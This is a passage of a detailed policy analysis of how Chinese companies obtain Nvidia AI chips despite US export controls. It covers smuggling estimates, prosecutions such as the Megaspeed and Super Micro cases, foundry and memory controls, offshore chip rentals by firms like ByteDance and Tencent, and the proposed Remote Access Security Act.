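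CNAS modeled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud provider in a third country, order large volumes directly from Nvidia or a server manufacturer, and ship part of each order to China. The researchers chose a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picked a value from each range and calculated the total number of chips smuggled.

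The result is extrapolated from a few known cases, mostly from news reports, so it depends heavily on how typical those cases are. As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of individual cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. That is close to the model's median, but sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

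Smuggling was not China's main source of computing power in 2024, according to CNAS's median estimate, which put smuggled chips at 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year. The estimates ranged from 1 to 40 percent. The rest of the capacity came from legally sold Nvidia H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

In a later analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the same trade. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, because an exporter in Malaysia has much more reason to hide the shipment than an importer in China. In one order that CNAS cites,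 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 64,000 chips.

The records cannot show what was inside the servers, and customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as two countries treating goods in transit differently. But a gap this large, on a route that prosecutors have described in several cases, is hard to dismiss. Malaysia is only one possible route. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organization C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace others, including purchases by Chinese universities.

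There is less evidence about who ends up with the chips. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected several reports about DeepSeek. In December 2025 The Information reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell in China. A senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of which chips it had used. If it does, its next paper will be weaker evidence of the chips it used than its account of training V3.

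### Prosecutions

The table shows the main cases in the committee's 2026 report. CNAS provides the value for the Singapore case. Apart from the one guilty plea, these are allegations. The last column gives each case's status when the committee reported.

| Case | Goods | Alleged method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Dell and Super Micro servers, $390 million in transactions | shell company posed as the final user | nine arrested, three charged |
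| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | chips worth tens of millions of dollars | at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | two charged |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Nvidia chips, $3.89 million in payments from China | Florida real estate company used as a front | four charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | workers relabeled chips with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters" | one guilty plea, two charged |
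| Super Micro, March 2026 | servers worth $2.5 billion | dummy servers and forged documents fooled auditors | three indicted |
| Thai front companies, March 2026 | 750 servers worth $170 million | front companies ordered servers from a California manufacturer | three charged |

The Super Micro case accounts for more than four-fifths of the value in the American cases. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. At $50,000 a chip, the case's $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, more than a third of CNAS's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. The alleged scheme may have run for more than a year, but its size makes the upper half of CNAS's range more plausible.

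The alleged method in that case also shows how an inspection can fail. Auditors could count the servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse and find as many as the supplier sold, even if the buyer had replaced them with dummies.

The H200s in Operation Gatekeeper needed a license that BIS would normally have refused. In January 2026, a month after prosecutors announced the case, BIS began to review applications to sell H200s to China case by case. It limited the volume of sales and required independent testing of the chips in the United States. According to the committee, Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could total more than 400,000 chips. These legal purchases would be almost three times CNAS's median estimate for a year of smuggling.

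The Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and called its record "extremely strong." The committee sees the growing number and size of the cases as a sign that the penalties do not deter anyone, and it wants Congress to raise them.

Finding smugglers is probably a bigger problem for BIS than low penalties. BIS can already fine a company twice the value of an illegal transaction, and CNAS thought several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. But BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, including those on Russia, while CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million.

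CNAS recommended that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a mechanism of this kind in advanced chips that leave the United States. This would help expose the dummy servers, because a dummy could not supply proof of a missing chip's location. It would not stop a customer in Beijing from remotely using a chip that stays in Malaysia.

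### Megaspeed

The largest case by value involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports suspicions that the company funneled at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. At $50,000 each, that would be 150,000 chips, though the real number would probably be lower because newer chips cost more.

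If Megaspeed kept the chips in its data centers and rented them to Chinese customers, it was generally using the legal gap that BIS left open until November 2026. If it knowingly sent them to China without a license, it committed a crime. And if its ultimate parent was Chinese, the headquarters rule required a license to sell it the chips, wherever they went afterwards.

The Department of Justice and the Commerce Department published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation while it was still open, an unusual step. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then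 took over the criminal investigation.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a less flattering account of the handover from The New York Times. According to unnamed officials, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book." The official timeline neither mentions nor contradicts the reported contact.

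On November 23, 2026, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, describes this as barring Megaspeed from American-made semiconductors. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, but the listing also covers other suppliers and every item subject to the EAR.

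Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason for the listing, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe in such a risk, a much lower standard than a criminal court applies, so the listing does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of December 1.

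Singapore is running its own investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Ng (2026), *What is Megaspeed and why are firms like it suspected of smuggling*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the US listing that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit could settle much of the dispute if outsiders can match the serial numbers of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers to Nvidia's sales records.

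Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the case to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but he told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

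He was more cautious about Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that the company smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, so the lack of proof is weak evidence either way. Nvidia also has an interest in the outcome because it sold the chips.

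Senators also asked about Jensen Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he did not believe she was a spy and denied giving her sensitive company information. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the relationship was not the main issue. She asked instead how Nvidia had profited at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

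The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 requires new licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries with a high risk of diversion. Konstantin Pilz, who studies China's access to computing power, told Rogelberg that smugglers would probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

Unlike a front company, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List often did not have to hide its connection to the real buyer, because BIS applied each listing only to the organization it named, as in the SenseTime case.

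In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. BIS counted indirect stakes and added the shares together, so a company would be covered if two listed companies each owned 25 percent of it. Suppliers would have to trace a customer's owners as well as look up its name.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. On October 9, 2025, China announced new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. China refines most of the world's supply. The controls would require a foreign company to get Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, even if the goods never passed through China. The United States claims similar power over foreign-made chips through its direct product provisions. China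 also adopted the American ownership test, and would normally refuse exports to companies owned 50 percent or more by foreign organizations on its own lists.

The two governments reached a truce at the end of October. China suspended its October controls for a year, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year starting November 10. Suppliers could again sell to unlisted subsidiaries under the old rules.

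At the end of the suspension's first year, neither the affiliates rule nor a permanent settlement took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the truce. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

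The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods. A Chinese subsidiary needs a license for an H100 whether or not its parent is on the Entity List. But many machine parts, ordinary chips and laboratory instruments need a license only if the buyer is listed, and a listed company can keep buying them through a subsidiary. The select committee wants Congress to pass the STOP Shells Act, which would write the ownership test into law. BIS could no longer suspend the test on its own as part of a trade deal.

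### The chips TSMC made for a front customer

Since 2020, US rules had barred foreign manufacturers that use American technology, including TSMC, from making chips for Huawei without a license. In October 2024, researchers took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of China's leading AI chips, and found that TSMC had made its main computing die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations.

The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. A foundry, which makes chips from its customers' designs, can study a design file but relies on the customer to explain what the chip is for and who will use it. According to the select committee, Sophgo ordered the dies as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

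TSMC made nearly three million of these dies. The 910B uses one and its successor, the 910C, uses two, so the dies would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs if none failed during assembly. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At that rate, Huawei would need more than seven years to make as many chips. The total is also about ten times CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024, although a 910C is at best about as good as an H100.

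Supplying Huawei in this way without a license was illegal, but TSMC's own responsibility depends partly on what it knew or should have known. The select committee reports a potential penalty of $1 billion. If BIS set that penalty at twice the value of the transactions, the dies sold for about $500 million in total, or $170 each. TSMC has since cut ties with other customers over similar concerns.

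BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Previously, a foundry could accept a customer's word that a chip was too weak to need a license. Under the new rule, it has to presume that any logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or better belongs in 3A090.a, the category for the strongest AI chips. The presumption can be overcome if BIS has approved the customer as a chip designer, or if the chip has few enough transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. The main limit is 30 billion transistors, with alternative limits for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

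A foundry or packaging company can estimate the number of transistors from the chip itself, so the count is harder to lie about than the chip's purpose. But the transistor limit does not match the performance thresholds in 3A090.a. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors, so half of one would have 27.1 billion, which is below the limit. That half would have a TPP of 2,496 and a performance density of about 6.04, so it would still need a license under 3A090.a. The exception does not make it legal to send such a chip to China, but it removes the presumption that would have alerted the foundry.

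The committee therefore wants BIS to abolish the exceptions for chips with fewer transistors and to vet designers faster. Faster vetting is important because, without the exceptions, an honest Chinese company designing a chip for cars could not get it made until BIS approved the company. The November 2026 rule narrows the exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster.

### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei also needed memory for its dies. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The short distance and the large number of connections let the processor read data much faster than from ordinary memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make it in large quantities.

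BIS did not restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China until December 2024. Chinese companies expected the control and bought heavily before it took effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Each Huawei Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so this would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. These purchases were legal at the time.

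The memory stockpile is enough for about as many 910Cs as Huawei could build with the dies from TSMC. The match may be a coincidence, since the estimates come from different sources and Huawei used some of the dies in 910Bs. But it means neither control would have held Huawei back much until it had used up both stockpiles. BIS acted on the dies and the memory within about six weeks of each other, after Huawei had obtained them.

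Once the stockpile runs out, HBM will be much harder for China to replace than ordinary memory. The committee cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China will make enough HBM in 2026 for only 275,000 910C chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the stockpile equals almost six years of production at that rate. The leading Chinese manufacturer, ChangXin Memory Technologies, had not begun mass-producing HBM when the committee wrote.

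The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covered stacks sold separately, but not memory already packaged with a processor. Every H20 that Nvidia sold in China therefore brought 96 gigabytes of HBM into the country.

### Chipmaking machines, parts and repairs

China could get around limits on chips and memory by making enough of its own, but it still needs foreign machines to do so, most of which it can buy legally. The committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the main foreign toolmakers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among these toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024.

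The controls vary by machine. Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon, and finer circuits generally need shorter wavelengths. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China altogether. According to the committee, this is why China still cannot make 5-nanometer chips in large numbers.

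The older deep ultraviolet machines are less strictly controlled. Many need a license only if going to certain factories, so a Chinese factory that officials have not identified as advanced can buy them. China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. A factory can use the best of these machines to make 7-nanometer chips by printing each layer in several steps, though this takes longer and more of the chips fail.

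Controls based on the factory have the same weakness as controls based on the customer. Huali Microelectronics, which was not on the Entity List when the committee wrote, was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometer production line in Shanghai. By the time the United States and its allies agree that a factory is advanced, the factory may already have all the machines it needs. Moving a machine from a permitted factory to a prohibited one may be illegal, but US officials need Beijing's permission to inspect a Chinese factory. They may wait weeks or months for a visit, and Chinese security staff escort them.

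Chipmaking machines also need spare parts, software updates and repairs. Under the October 2022 rules, Americans need a license to do this work in China's advanced chip factories, but Chinese and Dutch engineers do not. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese factories were using second-hand components and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines, which could then make 7-nanometer chips for phones and AI. Whether an upgrade is illegal depends on where the parts came from, which factory received them and who did the work.

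The MATCH Act, which the committee supports, would extend the controls on essential machines to all of China. It would also ban servicing any machine subject to the EAR in an advanced Chinese factory. The United States would first ask its allies to adopt matching restrictions. If they did not, it would use its power over foreign goods made with American technology.

The committee's best argument is the success of the 2019 restriction, but that sale was the easiest to block because ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, so one government could stop it. Other kinds of machine have several suppliers, and Chinese toolmakers are improving. Their share of the equipment that Chinese chip factories use rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, partly because the Chinese government pressed the factories to buy from them. A broader ban would give those toolmakers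 more customers.

Controls on parts and repairs may be more useful than another limit on new chipmaking machines, because they can still affect the machines China has already bought. A smuggled H100 can run for years without help from Nvidia, but a machine that prints circuits a few nanometers across needs constant maintenance, and its owner may need parts that only the original manufacturer makes.

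## 2025 to 2026: Chinese AI companies rent chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad does not have to smuggle them or find someone to repair them, because a foreign provider buys the hardware legally and maintains it. The tenders Reuters found in 2024 were mostly worth tens of thousands of dollars. By the end of 2025, Tencent reportedly had contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with a single Japanese provider. A few months later, rented chips may well have been the largest source of computing power for Chinese AI companies.

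### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. It gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta, Indonesia, according to a Tom's Hardware summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers containing them to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for around $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, so Indosat got 2,304 of them at about $43,000 each. Indosat kept the servers and rented their computing power to INF Tech. The legality of the arrangement depends on the chips having stayed in Jakarta, which they did, although PC Gamer describes them as having made their way to China.

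Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it was not an export. PC Gamer reports that Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. But an Entity List entry covered only the organizations it named. Inspur's stake alone would not have brought Aivres under the Affiliates Rule of 2025 either, because that rule's ownership threshold is 50 percent.

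Aivres did export the servers when it sold them to Indosat, but BIS did not then require a license to export them to Indonesia. The headquarters rule did not apply either, because Indosat, not INF Tech, received the chips. Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024, which is presumably when Indosat placed the order, since Nvidia did not ship Blackwell chips until the very end of that year. Even if the racks arrived in 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule did not affect the sale, because BIS dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

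Fudzilla also reports that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as a customer. Aivres therefore knew that a company in Shanghai would use the servers. Under BIS's May 2025 guidance, that knowledge was a red flag but did not by itself require a license, because software for finance and health is normally unrelated to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

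Indosat's rental to INF Tech counted as a service under BIS's 2009 letter. The controls on US persons did not apply to Indosat, an Indonesian company. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware, though some people worried that blacklisted companies might rent chips the same way.

Each Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the raw computing power of an H100, so INF Tech had access to the equivalent of roughly 5,800 H100s. The cluster is small for a leading AI developer, but at 40 percent of its peak speed, it could do as much computing in about 17 days as it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

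### Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba

Tencent's arrangement in Japan is several times larger. Benzinga (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that Tencent was using Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, in a data center near Osaka. The chips belong to Datasection, a Japanese company that sold marketing services until it moved into AI infrastructure in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment says the deal gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, but the Financial Times passage quoted by Wccftech says only that the contracts cover "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 chips.

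All 15,000 chips would be equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. If the contracts cover only those chips, Tencent is paying at least $80,000 for each one it uses, almost twice what Indosat paid per chip to buy its own. The price presumably includes electricity, buildings and Datasection's profit, and it may cover other sites. According to MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), Tencent also uses chips in Australia.

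The arrangement was legal for the same reasons as INF Tech's. Tencent also dealt with Datasection through a third party, so a supplier that looked only at Datasection's direct customer might not have found Tencent.

Datasection has continued to expand. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* describes plans for 5,000 newer B300 chips in Inzai, near Tokyo, and a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok. The company expects each site to bring in 15.9 billion yen in the year ending March 2027. These sites may also serve non-Chinese customers.

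ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents chips from a British provider, Nscale. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes a deal for chips in an Nscale data center in Norway. The formal customer was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filing to sell shares in the United States did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

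Nscale's Chinese business is larger than this one contract. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Nscale's customers include ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia.

The largest clusters are probably in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have used Nvidia chips in data centers there to train their latest language models. It expects Chinese customers to take up much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. ByteDance's main site appears to be a cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, treats this cluster as the biggest variable in its estimate of rented computing power and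 gives only ranges for Alibaba's and Tencent's projects in Southeast Asia.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in the United States, but most of the chips they rent are elsewhere. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's explanation that the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders.

### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

In July 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then publicly accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using the same kind remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began to review how Chinese AI companies use Nvidia hardware overseas, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*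 (Stanciuc, 2026).

The reviewers drew up one list of countries with black markets that send restricted chips to China, and another of countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for enforcement staff because the rentals were generally legal, but BIS could use it to see where a new rule would have the most effect. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved a draft rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Bloomberg reported that the White House official had not coordinated the accusation with the department.

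Moonshot is accused of buying smuggled chips, which is a crime, and of renting chips in Thailand, which was usually lawful. The accusation does not establish where Moonshot trained K3 or which of these two sources of chips, if either, it used. Moonshot might also have trained K3 in one country and run the finished model in another. *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the company mainly wanted European chips for running models, although it also asked about training clusters.

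K3's high scores do not prove a particular chip rental either. Gupta and colleagues could not identify Tencent's exact chips from the published code of Hunyuan-Large, and a benchmark score reveals much less about chips than code does. K3 still led to the review because it made officials doubt that the controls were holding China back.

By November, Chinese companies were trying to rent chips abroad before Washington responded to the scandal over Jensen Huang with new restrictions, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Nvidia had also begun to limit such business. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes a quota that requires at least 51 percent of its cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese. If Nvidia measures this by revenue, Nscale would have missed the quota in 2025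 because of ByteDance alone.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

No public register records who rents AI chips, so researchers estimate the total. ChinaTalk tried to count every chip available to Chinese companies, whether bought, made, smuggled or rented. It converted each type into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The shares in the table are calculated from its central estimates, and the ranges are its 90 percent confidence intervals.

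| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented through the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million | 16% |

The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports because the sellers publish their accounts. It is least confident about rentals, and the ranges overlap so much that Chinese-made chips could easily be the larger source.

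For rentals, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation, the same method CNAS used for smuggling. It entered a range of sizes for each known cluster, such as ByteDance's in Johor. The range for INF Tech's cluster was much narrower because the number of chips there is known. ChinaTalk used tenders and other reports to add ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then multiplied the result by a factor that is largely a guess, to allow for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say.

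A second ChinaTalk article started instead from demand, estimating how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Its estimate was also about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the two authors compared results only after they had finished. The agreement gives some support to the total, but not to the share that is rented, because demand for computing does not show where the chips are.

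A Chinese government speech, cited in a comment on the ChinaTalk article, provides another rough check on the chips inside China. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to the 1.8 million total of ChinaTalk's estimates for everything except rentals. It would equal only about 0.8 million H100s if the government counted 8-bit operations.

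The rented share also depends on the estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, nearly 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's. Using Epoch AI's figure would raise the total to about three million and lower the rented share only slightly, to 34 percent.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative founded by Konstantin Pilz, published a report in December 2026 that describes six routes by which China gets computing power. The report finds that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centers in the United States. According to Rogelberg, the center attributes most of that share to ByteDance and expects the company to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips in the United States by the end of the year.

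If ByteDance's 60,000 chips make up between half and all of the American 13 percent, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 460,000 to 920,000 Blackwell chips worldwide, or about 1.2 to 2.3 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate, made eight months earlier, is slightly below this range. But the true total could be far outside it, because the center's estimate of ByteDance's American rentals runs from 10,000 to 200,000 chips.

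Researchers know much less about how much computing power China rents than about how much it makes and buys, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The post adds that the US government reportedly caps H200 licenses at 75,000 chips per customer, but had set no such cap on rentals. A South China Morning Post forecast, reported in Russian in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), puts the number of rented chips at one million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast was made in October, before BIS restricted rentals abroad.

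The evidence therefore supports a figure of around one million H100-equivalents for 2026, with a wide margin of error. Several of these estimates probably use the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How far the hardware controls held Chinese developers back

By ChinaTalk's central estimates, Chinese companies would have had only 48 percent of the computing power they did without rented and smuggled chips. That figure slightly overstates the effect, since they would probably have bought more Chinese chips or H20s instead. The computing power they rented abroad equaled more than half of the computing power inside China, and renting was legal for most of this period.

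Rented chips are also better than most of what Chinese companies can buy at home. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. A developer needs fewer Nvidia chips for the same training run, which makes the cluster easier to connect and operate. Smuggled chips can be as powerful as rented ones, but ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service them.

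Chinese companies can probably use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data center. During training, the chips need to exchange data quickly with each other, and they can all be in one building in Johor while the engineers are in Beijing. ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly trained models this way. A comment on ChinaTalk's article more plausibly suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

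Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. That is true for a single training run, but over several years the difference is large, because the chips' owner can refuse to renew the contract and a government can order the owner to stop providing access.

The controls still held Chinese developers back. ChinaTalk's total is only about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. TIME reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind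 their competitors, partly because of the controls and partly because of a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

The shortage probably affected smaller companies most. Tencent and ByteDance could sign contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars and reserve chips for years at a time, which few startups could afford. For the largest companies, the controls mostly changed where the chips were and who owned them.

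New production in China was unlikely to replace rented chips soon. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, while the United States will make 6.89 million. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, Huawei's output would equal at most 400,000 H100s, less than half the number Chinese companies were already renting.

Licensed imports could grow faster. TIME cites an estimate that the January 2026 rules could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 H200s, which have the same raw computing power as H100s. If they all arrived, legal imports would total about 1.35 million H100-equivalents and exceed ChinaTalk's estimate for rentals. But the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, and Chinese companies could still legally use Blackwell chips only by renting them.

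## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over controlling rented chips

Chinese companies could legally rent so many chips because BIS controlled only the movement of hardware. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS also control the use of chips over a network. The House passed the bill in 2024 and again in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate both times. People disagreed about whether BIS needed a new law to restrict rentals, and whether it should restrict them at all.

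### What the act would change

ECRA gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and over certain activities of US persons. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would add remote access to this list. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, such as a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

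The secretary would have wide discretion in applying this test, because the text does not define "serious risk" or list the uses that might create one. The secretary could apparently make one determination for a whole category, such as training large models on Blackwell chips, rather than judge each rental separately. A foreign customer who stored photographs on an American server would be unaffected unless the secretary found that this use also posed a serious risk.

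Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the text lists no countries, so BIS could also use the power against a customer in France. This breadth helps explain the opposition. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) describes industry groups and foreign governments as wary of such broad authority over an international service.

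ECRA does not treat a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, so a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary could rent chips without engaging in remote access as the act defines it. But an engineer who logged in to those chips from Beijing would still be a foreign person.

Under the act, BIS could require licenses for remote access, as it does for exports, and punish violations. Several amendments cover both providing and using access, so BIS could act against the cloud provider as well as its customer. The definition includes access through negligence, but the act would not lower the standard of proof for criminal penalties.

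The act leaves the definition of an export unchanged and adds remote access as a separate category, so the existing license requirements for exporting chips would not automatically apply to renting them. BIS would have to write a new rule. Tan, however, describes the act as redefining exports to include remote access. The text also allows the administration to act without requiring it to, although Gabe Amo, a Democrat who managed the debate for his party, told the House that the bill "demands that the administration act."

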